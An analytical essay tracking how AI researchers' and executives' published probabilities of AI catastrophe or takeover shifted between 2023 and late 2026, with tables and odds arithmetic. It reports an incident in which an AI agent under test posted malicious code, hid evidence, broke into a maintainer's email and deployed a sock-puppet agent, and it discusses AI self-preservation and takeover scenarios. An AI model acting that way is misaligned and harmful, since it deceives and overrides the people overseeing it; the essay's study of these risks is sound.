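Most people who start with a low figure should also expect it to fall more often than it rises. Suppose someone at 10% expects next year's news to move them to either 8% or 16%. If their beliefs are consistent, the probability-weighted average of those two figures must equal 10%, so they must think the fall three times as likely as the rise (0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%). It is therefore a little surprising that so few people who started low have lowered their figures. But they all follow the same news, so ten of their figures rising together is much less surprising than ten independent rises would be.

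The other explanation is that people stop publishing figures when they become less worried. Bengio gave a number in 2023, when he was alarmed, but not in January 2026, when he was hopeful. He doesn't seem to have given one when he was alarmed again in September either, so he may have stopped using numbers altogether. Alexander and Young are counterexamples, but both published without being asked. Researchers who give figures only when an interviewer asks may never report a fall, because AI safety podcasts tend to invite people who are worried.

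Rounding can also hide small falls, as it did with Alexander's unpublished 18%. For someone at 10%, the most likely change in an ordinary year is a drop to 9% or 8%, which few people would announce, while a jump to 20% might well prompt a post. A good test would be to ask everyone who gave a figure in 2023 the same questions again, including those who are no longer interviewed.

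## Geoffrey Hinton: the same figure, a nearer date

Geoffrey Hinton's headline figure has stayed between 10% and 20% since 2023, but the period it covers has become shorter. Earlier reports usually attached his figure to a period of 20 or 30 years. In September 2026, he accepted 10% as the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. A list with one number per person would not show this change.

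| Date | Where he said it | Figure | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public remarks in the year he left Google | About 10% | A catastrophe for humanity | 30 years in an early PauseAI caption |
| June 2024 | Session with METR | Over 50% on his own reasoning, 10–20% after weighing others' views | Existential risk from AI | None |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years in press reports |
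| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takeover | None |
| July 2025 | Interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Death of all humans | Ten years, from the question |
| October 2026 | *The Guardian* | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" in a retelling |
| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None |

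The only visible rise in Hinton's estimate is from 10% to a range of 10% to 20%. In December 2024, an interviewer on the BBC asked him whether he had changed his mind about the one in ten chance. He said not really, and gave 10% to 20%. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his warnings, reports that Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor, remarked that Hinton was going up, and Hinton replied that if anything he was. But he had already given the same range six months earlier to METR, a research group that tests AI models. Even a move from 10% to 20% would multiply his odds by only 2.25.

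Hinton changed the outcome he was estimating more often than he changed the number. On CBS he was talking about AI taking control, which people might survive, according to Nolan's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025). He was confident only that the probability was between 1% and 99%. Three months later, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reported that he gave a 20% chance of "catastrophic harm" within 20 years. Such harm need not end in takeover or extinction.

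### From thirty years to ten

*Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about Evan Hubinger's claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

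Hinton had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Business Insider* report. He also thought it silly to put the chance at only 1%.

At a constant yearly rate, a 10% to 20% risk over 30 years is about 0.35% to 0.74% a year. Over ten years, it is about 1.0% to 2.2% a year. Someone who kept saying "10% to 20%" while shortening the period from 30 years to ten would have tripled their estimate of the yearly risk.

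Hinton's own rise is probably smaller than that. On *Newsnight* he endorsed 10%, which over ten years is about 1.0% a year. That rate is three times the bottom of the older range but only 1.4 times the top. The News International and 字母榜 both make the rise look larger by reporting his answer as above 10%, which was Hubinger's claim.

The starting point of 30 years is also doubtful. In May 2023 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. So he had given up the longest of his three periods by the year he first said 10%. If he had about 20 years in mind when he gave 10% to 20% in 2024, his yearly risk was already about 0.5% to 1.1%, and shortening the period to ten years would double it. His July 2025 figure covers a broader outcome but fits this estimate, since 20% over 20 years is about 1.1% a year.

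A constant rate also poorly describes a danger that would mostly arrive with superintelligence. Suppose that in 2024 Hinton had been certain superintelligence would come within 30 years, thought every year equally likely, and gave it a 15% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. He would have put the risk at 15% over the next 30 years and 5% over the next ten. If by 2026 he was certain it would come within ten years, but thought it no more dangerous than before, his estimate of the ten-year risk would have tripled to 15%, the same as his 30-year estimate.

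### Back to decades in October

*The Guardian* interviewed Hinton in Toronto for an article published on 13 October, five weeks after *Newsnight*. In the article, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) writes that Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "in the coming decades" at 10% to 20%. This sounds as if he has returned to the longer period.

The two statements can both be true, because the coming decades include the next ten years, but they don't fit a constant yearly risk. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years would grow to 27% over 30 years, and a 20% risk would grow to 49%. If the risk is 10% to 20% over both periods, at least half of it must fall in the next ten years. Hinton could hold both views if he expects superintelligence soon and thinks that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the arrival.

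A simpler explanation is that the October figure is an old one. Constantin writes that Hinton "has put" the chance at 10% to 20%, which is how a reporter would summarise a known position, and she gives the period in her own words rather than quoting him. 字母榜 treats the figure as something he said in the new interview, but its article is unreliable about his *Newsnight* answer. In a weaker report, Puresource News says he gave a 10% to 20% chance within 30 years at a New York conference around the start of June 2026. If that is accurate, he either shortened the period over the summer or never saw a conflict between the two periods.

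His other remarks that autumn point to a nearer date. He told *The Guardian* that people have only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in mid-September, after briefing US senators, he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. These are deadlines for acting, and any catastrophe could come many years after people miss them. There is good evidence that Hinton expects the danger sooner, but much weaker evidence that he thinks catastrophe has become more likely overall.

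### AI that cares about people

Hinton also found a reason for hope while the period he gave was shrinking. In August 2025 he argued that people couldn't expect to control a superintelligence, because it would have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. Fortune (2025) reports that he therefore wants developers to give AI a "maternal instinct" toward people.

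In a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* that Ma describes, Hinton explained why intelligence alone wouldn't be enough to keep people safe. If somebody told an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But it could also adopt goals of its own along the way, such as staying in operation, and see people as an obstacle to them. Hinton thought people might be safer if the AI's main concern were their well-being. At present, he said, its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has.

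The idea would lower his figure only if he thought developers were likely to carry it out in time, and a nearer date gives them less time. The new hope and the shorter period may have roughly cancelled out, leaving his figure unchanged, but he hasn't said so. 字母榜 reports that he expects self-improving AI systems to raise the chance of extinction.

### Why he gave two figures in 2024

At the METR session, Hinton put his independent impression of the risk above 50%, but he gave 10% to 20% as his all-things-considered figure because many other people think the risk is much smaller.

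To arrive at 10% to 20%, Hinton must have given other people's judgement more weight than his own. Even if his own view had been exactly 50%, averaging it equally with the view of a colleague who saw no risk would have given 25%. If he took the general view to be 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, an answer of 20% would mean that he gave his own view a weight of one third (1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5%), and an answer of 10% would mean a weight of one ninth.

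Some allowance of this kind is reasonable, because a person who disagrees with many well-informed people may be the one who is mistaken. Hinton knows that other pioneers, such as Yann LeCun, have seen the same evidence and aren't alarmed. But deferring to other people works best when they haven't also deferred to others.

Ten experts could each put the risk at 50% by their own reasoning while the published consensus is 5%. If each gives their own view a weight of one third and the consensus two thirds, they all publish 20%. If they repeat this a year later with 20% as the consensus, they publish 30%, and the year after that about 37%. A newspaper could report that expert alarm was rising every year, although nobody had learned anything new about AI or changed their own view.

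The same habit can hide a real change. If Hinton's own view rose from 50% to 80% and he gave it a weight of one ninth, his all-things-considered figure would rise by only about three percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed within a range of 10% to 20%. He doesn't appear to have published an updated independent impression since June 2024, though that would be the most useful number for judging whether he has become more worried.

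### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked such figures in September 2026. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he said it was irresponsible to predict that AI could destroy humanity in a few years. Soon afterwards, on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," according to Constantin. He called Hinton's 10% to 20% "not grounded on science" and said a number doesn't become scientific just because a scientist gives it.

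Hinton replied that nobody can estimate this risk scientifically because nothing like it has happened before, so everyone goes by gut feeling. 字母榜 reports that he found it interesting that people's gut feelings tend to match their financial interests. Nvidia earns its money from AI chips, which is a fair reason to discount Huang's confidence, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. The figure of zero that 字母榜 attributes to Huang has no better scientific basis than Hinton's.

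Huang's complaint about the track record can't apply to extinction, since none of the periods Hinton has mentioned has ended. Hinton also offered a counterexample, telling *The Guardian* that AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another had sounded like fiction a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said, as Constantin reports. Agents of that kind had attacked Hugging Face in July.

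Hinton's main answer was that he wanted to convey that the risk is serious, not to predict anything specific. He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would also refuse at 1%, so his argument holds even if his number is much too high. It fails only if the risk is tiny, as Huang believes, and the bus comparison doesn't show whether it is.

In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, the host of the podcast Keen On goes further and reads Hinton's 10% to 20% as an admission that he has no more idea than anyone else. That can't be quite right, because someone with no idea would have no grounds for calling 1% silly or for going above 50% on his own reasoning.

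But if Hinton gives the number mainly as a warning, he has little reason to revise it whenever his belief shifts from, say, 12% to 18%. The unchanged number is then weak evidence that his belief has stayed the same since 2023, and a yearly risk of 0.35% is far more exact than anything he meant. In November, when Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked whether AI could really exterminate humanity, he gave no number but replied that there was "a significant chance of that". He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it, but weren't putting in nearly enough effort.

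## Paul Christiano: from an eventual risk to a risk within a year

Changes in Paul Christiano's views are much easier to see than changes in Hinton's, because Christiano has given a separate probability for each question, while Hinton has given roughly the same range for several different ones. In 2023 Christiano estimated the risk from very powerful AI, whenever it arrived. By November 2026 he was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months.

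Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

AI Impacts' table includes Christiano's 2019 estimate that the risk of failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. This is different from a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a 20% chance of losing half the future's value would also reduce its expected value by 10%. In March 2023, Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10% to 20%, without specifying exactly what the figure covered.

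### The list of April 2023

In April 2023, on the podcast Bankless, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at maybe 10% to 20%. In the same interview he spoke of up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, as Fortune (2023) reported. He saw people misinterpreting these numbers, so he published a list of his probabilities on LessWrong. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, another LessWrong post, reprints the list and turns it into diagrams. It has three main figures:

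- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly damaging its future within those ten years

The outcomes overlap, so the figures can't be added together. His 46% breaks down like this:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over and most humans die | 11% |
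| AI systems take over and most humans survive | About 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way and most humans survive | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The second row is approximate because Christiano's 22% for takeover had no deadline. When a reader asked about this, he replied that nearly all of his takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the risk in that period from the total.

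He also split the 22% by which systems take over, assigning 15% to AI that humans build and 7% to smarter AI that those systems then build. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that estimate.

Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and his figures took into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent disaster. He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Those three answers span a fourfold range in odds, from 1:2 to 2:1.

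### How the list became "50%"

Public lists of p(doom) figures have usually given Christiano a single 50%. That number may come from the podcast or from rounding up the 46%, but either way it misleads anyone who takes doom to mean extinction. He put the probability of most humans dying at only 20%, and extinction can't be more likely than that. Of the 46 percentage points, 26 cover outcomes in which most people survive, and 24 cover outcomes in which AI systems never take over.

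Some people made the opposite mistake. One LessWrong reader, who thought it 80% to 90% likely that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, had believed Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The reader was surprised that their estimates weren't so far apart.

Christiano's estimate also depended heavily on what people do. Another reader thought disaster at least 95% likely unless society responded effectively. Christiano answered that if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would give a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, compared with 15% in the world he expected. If nobody ever tried, he would put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80% to 90%. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, partly because it is hard to separate voluntary safety measures from regulation.

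### The September 2026 footnote

On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

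The three-year figure includes the first year. Christiano gave humanity a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three. If it gets through the first, its chance of getting through the next two is therefore 0.85 / 0.96, or about 89%. Spread evenly, the remaining risk is about 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first year. This fits his forecast that AI might take from several months to several years to fully automate AI research, since the first year could easily pass before the most dangerous systems existed.

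He called both figures "all-things-considered", but it isn't clear that he gave weight to other people's opinions, as Hinton did. In 2023 Christiano used the phrase to mean that his figures accounted for people's efforts to prevent disaster. In 2026 he gave no separate estimate based on his own view alone. He said that the numbers were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

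The news site Semafor ran the story under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano had written that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". This is much weaker than predicting extinction, and his 4% and 15% are probabilities of the loss of control.

In the LessWrong comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one reader thought that Christiano had softened his writing because he was now a director. Another agreed that this was possible but found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. If he did choose milder words, he may have chosen milder numbers too, though nobody in the discussion gave evidence that he had.

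### The coin flip in Toronto

Two months later, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton. He opened with the claim he considered most important, that the world faces "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also covers a takeover that everyone survives.

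He gave no overall number for this high risk, but said that if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way, the result would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He gave no timeframe in that sentence, but Wells and Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, report it as covering the next three years. This is the most natural reading, because he had just used the same period in his opening. He hoped that governments would reduce the risk by slowing development, but said that even with realistic policy responses the risk "remains exceptionally high".

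Other reports changed the time period of the estimate. Mowshowitz gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead, but doesn't specify a period. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, applies the 50% chance to "the next year or so".

Wilkins also attributes to Christiano a 20% chance that within a year people will be "dead or enslaved" or unable to live normally because of AI. Buck Shlegeris, the head of the research group Redwood Research, wrote that on X. Dellinger quotes both men in one article and attributes the words correctly, but Wilkins, who cites Dellinger, seems to have merged them. A day later the same mistake appeared in the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026). Someone compiling estimates could now find two articles that attribute to Christiano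 a figure he never gave.

He also told the audience that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for AI to be the more likely cause, a typical listener's chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be more than about 20%. At 20%, cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. The AI figure is a lifetime risk, so it doesn't contradict his much lower figures for the next year.

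### "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"

In an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) asked Christiano to estimate the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in the next six to 12 months. Christiano replied that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow.

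The next day's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), turned his comparison into an estimate. Compared with the September footnote, the headline makes his estimate appear to have jumped from 4% to 10% in ten weeks.

The two statements match closely in what they cover. Irreversible loss of control and AI takeover are nearly the same outcome, both figures are for one year, and neither assumes that developers race. The year in the November statement ends about ten weeks later, but the later window adds less than half a percentage point, even if the risk in those extra weeks runs at the 6% yearly rate that the September forecast gives for years two and three.

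In odds, though, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1%, 1 to 24 at 4% and 1 to 9 at 10%, so going from 1% to 4% multiplies them by about four, and going from 4% to 10% multiplies them by less than three. Christiano's November answer is therefore compatible with the view he held in September. Even a real move to 10% would be smaller than the fourfold range that he described in 2023 as ordinary day-to-day variation.

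Even so, he probably did become more worried. He used 10% as the baseline when he said that racing would carry "significantly more" risk, which would be odd if he still put the risk at 4%. He also cited evidence from the previous few weeks. But the size of the increase is unknown, so it is more careful to quote his wording than to record his estimate as 10%.

### Which other figures can be compared

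| Date | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None, but mostly within ten years of powerful AI | None stated | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | None | None stated | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | None | No effort to avoid it | 50% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | 20% |
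| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years from powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | 46% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
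| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow development | Significantly more than 10% |

Christiano's view changed more between 2023 and 2026 than the move from 46% to a coin flip suggests. More than half of the 46% was for outcomes other than a takeover, and its ten-year period would begin only once powerful AI arrived.

Comparing the two 15% figures is just as misleading, because the one from 2023 has no deadline and the one from September 2026 covers only the period to September 2029. His forecasts of AI progress help put them on the same scale. In October 2023 he told Patel that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture most of a star's energy, had about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. If his 22% for takeover applied equally to AI that arrived early, the implied chance of a takeover by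 2030 was about 3% (0.15 × 0.22). In September 2026 he gave 15% for a slightly earlier deadline, which is about five times as high. This estimate is rough, because he might have thought early AI more dangerous, but it suggests a much larger change than the move from September to November.

Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years can't be compared directly with his November estimate of a coin flip over three years, because only the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development. He could have held both views in September. For example, if he put the risk at 50% with a race between developers and 5% without one, a 22% chance of a race would give about 15% overall (0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5%). He has given no three-year figure for November that doesn't assume a race. If his one-year risk had really reached 10%, and each of the next two years were at least as dangerous, that figure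 would be at least 27%.

The coin flip is most comparable to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. The probability is the same and the conditions are similar, though not identical, but he now expected the outcome to be decided within three years. Mowshowitz writes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016.

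Timing may not explain the whole change. If a race carries a one in three chance of superintelligence each year, the chance over three years is about 70% (1 − (2/3)³). For the chance of takeover in that time to reach 50%, a superintelligence built in a race would have to take over about 70% of the time (0.5 / 0.7), up from his 50% in 2023. At that rate, the risk of takeover in the first year is about 24%, which fits "significantly more than 10%". He may have become somewhat more pessimistic about reckless development as well as expecting it sooner, but his estimates ordinarily vary by almost as much as the difference between 50% and 70%.

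### What changed his mind

In September Christiano gave two main reasons for thinking the danger was close. First, OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Second, he thought this automation could lead to an intelligence explosion, and that six months might then bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He called the evidence for such an explosion "very uncertain".

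He was also worried about how companies train AI agents. They reward the agents for results, and researchers had long argued that this could teach an agent to seek power and hide what it had done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theoretical possibility. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in Toronto he described one such incident, from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and used a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue for the code.

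By November he had more evidence that AI was advancing quickly. According to Constantin, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. He also cited research by METR that, according to a summary in the interview with Patel, showed that AI progress had doubled. In Toronto he said that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what he would expect to see "shortly before something really bad". Such signs would justify a move from 4% to 10% if they were about 2.7 times as likely when a takeover is coming within the year as when it isn't.

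Christiano doubted that a late slowdown would work because security at the AI companies was weak. He told Patel that if a company built a dangerous system and then held it back, somebody could steal the system or the methods behind it and continue the work. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic and gained enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had fixed their security, which he thought would take months and possibly a year.

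Christiano thought no single existing approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, so the hope was that AI systems would find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Carlsmith had described much the same bet a year earlier. Häggström (2026) notes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Christiano carefully stressed the uncertainty in his forecast of when the explosion might come.

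The METR research also prompted Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to revise its views, which Mowshowitz (2026) presents alongside Christiano's new predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland, who works on the project, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. His warning and Christiano's aren't independent, because they rest partly on the same evidence.

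## Heads of AI companies

About six weeks before Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, a TMZ reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, the company's head, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said it was "very low" but wouldn't give a number or a range. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he added that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

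Other heads of AI companies do give probabilities but rarely change them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have repeated similar figures for years, though their descriptions of the danger have varied considerably. They have products to sell, so they may have reasons to state a higher or lower number than they believe.

### Sam Altman: no number

In an interview published in October 2025, Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously". This is consistent with calling the risk "very low", since even a 1% chance of extinction would be worth taking seriously.

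Sam Altman sounded much more worried on 11 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that no gamble with humanity was OK and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he considered even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. Asked whether the risk was 10%, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate.

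His remark, like Bengio's that even 1% was too much, was about how much risk he would tolerate, so it should not be listed as his own estimate of 10%. The 2030 deadline is also odd. If the 10% came from Evan Hubinger's post that week, the period should run to 2036.

On 5 October, *Vanity Fair* published an interview in which Altman said the chance of AI ending human civilisation was not zero. According to 赵's Chinese summary, *Altman深度访谈*, Altman thought it would also be catastrophic if a few companies or countries used AI to concentrate power. A p(doom) that included this second danger could be well above "very low".

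All these remarks are consistent with an unchanged estimate of, say, 1%. Altman's actions are stronger evidence that he became more worried. He postponed OpenAI's share listing until at least 2027, citing safety, and held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed the company's safety standards.

### Dario Amodei: 10% to 25%, then 25%

Amodei gave his range of 10% to 25% in 2023. At an Axios event on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

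The evidence does not support recording Amodei's 25% as a rise from 10%, which would mean that the odds had tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. He probably just gave the top of his old range of 10% to 25%, because Axios notes that he had used 25% before. The outcome he was estimating may also have changed. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Axios describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could mean either, or a worldwide dictatorship. His two percentages also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he seems to have been dividing the possibilities roughly into two groups.

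Dario Amodei's warnings were stronger in 2026, but he gave no probability with them. In a January essay of nearly 20,000 words, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Like Geoffrey Hinton's shorter timeline, this does not necessarily imply a higher probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises the warning as conditional, with damage on the scale of civilisation unless people intervene quickly and intelligently.

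In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI might be able to seize the whole internet with a swarm of agents in only six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He was forecasting what AI will be able to do, and he gave no odds that it would happen. *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that he also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but it was published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, and may be wrong. Reporters that autumn were still quoting his last known estimate of 10% to 25%, which he gave before the Hugging Face break-in and most of the rapid progress of 2026.

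### Elon Musk: 10% to 20%, in many versions

By March 2024, Musk, whose companies build the AI model Grok, was putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at up to 20%, and thought people should build it anyway. Since then, the outcome he describes has changed much more than the probability he gives. Reilly, in *The Spectator*, quotes his answers to investors in Riyadh and to the US senator Ted Cruz. Sportskeeda, a sports news site, has part of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, and Gigafact's *Elon Musk* has a transcript from X Takeover, an event for Tesla fans.

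| Date | Audience | What Musk said | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Investors in Riyadh | "10 to 20 per cent, that it goes bad" | None |
| 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Only 20% chance of annihilation" | None |
| 2025 | Ted Cruz, who had asked about killer robots annihilating humanity | "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent" | Five to ten years |
| 2025 | Tesla fans | "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", and 10% for something "like Terminator" | None |

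Musk gave investors the vaguest version of his estimate and told fans the good news first. The questions he was asked explain some of this difference, since Cruz, not Musk, brought up killer robots. If Musk were adjusting his estimate to please each audience, the number should vary more than it does.

Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation" may cover miserable futures as well as extinction. In the same conversation with Rogan, he said one possible outcome was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone, which most people would survive.

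Musk's 2025 answer to Cruz, on the senator's show, is the most useful of the four because it has a deadline, but it covers a wide range of annual risk. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 20% over five years is about 4.4%. The low end is almost the same as the estimate Hubinger gave in September 2026, which caused general alarm.

Musk hasn't published a clear revision of his estimate. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. Coverage in September 2026 repeated his earlier range.

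### Demis Hassabis, Benjamin Mann, Emmett Shear and Emad Mostaque

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2024 that the risk was above zero and "worth researching really carefully". He, Altman and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This suggests that they thought the risk was large enough to act on, which is more than "above zero" implies.

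Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of 0% to 10% in a podcast published in July 2025. The 0% can't be literal, because no evidence could raise a probability of exactly 0%. If he meant between nearly zero and 10%, he was still much more hopeful than Amodei was two months later, unless the two had different outcomes in mind.

Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. Public lists give his estimate as 5% to 50%, without a date. It is therefore unclear whether he gave it during those few days, the only time he had a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation.

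Mostaque gave the highest figure of the seven, 50%, in December 2024, after he had stepped down as head of Stability AI.

None of these four appears to have published a newer figure, even after September 2026, when reporters were asking almost everybody in the industry.

### A forecast of one's own conduct

Heads of AI companies are estimating a probability of catastrophe that their own decisions affect, so unlike researchers outside the companies, they can't treat AI development as something other people do.

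A company head's p(doom) can depend partly on how likely he thinks his own company is to build superintelligence first. Suppose he puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if his company is first and 30% if a more careless rival is. If he thinks the two are equally likely to be first, his p(doom) is 25%. If his company pulls ahead and he now gives it an 80% chance, his p(doom) falls to 22% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30%), even though his estimate of the risk from each company hasn't changed.

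The same example explains why a company head might keep building something he considers so dangerous. He thinks humanity would be worse off if he stopped and the rival carried on. He can therefore believe his own estimate and stay, despite the common retort that anyone who really believed it would quit. That retort would work against someone at 99%, who would gain very little by beating the rival. People with estimates that high probably don't start AI companies, or don't stay at them, which by itself would keep company heads' estimates in the low and middle range.

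Nolan's list of the notable risks in Anthropic's share prospectus includes Amodei's reputation. Every probability of catastrophe that Amodei gives reaches customers, regulators, staff and now shareholders, and an answer that suits one group can alarm another.

### Numbers as advertising

Critics say that giving a frightening probability of catastrophe is a way of boasting, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. Futurism made this charge against AI leaders when it covered Amodei's January essay. When Hubinger gave his figure weeks before Anthropic's listing, many people took it for fear marketing, as Axios reports, while others thought it was a communications disaster.

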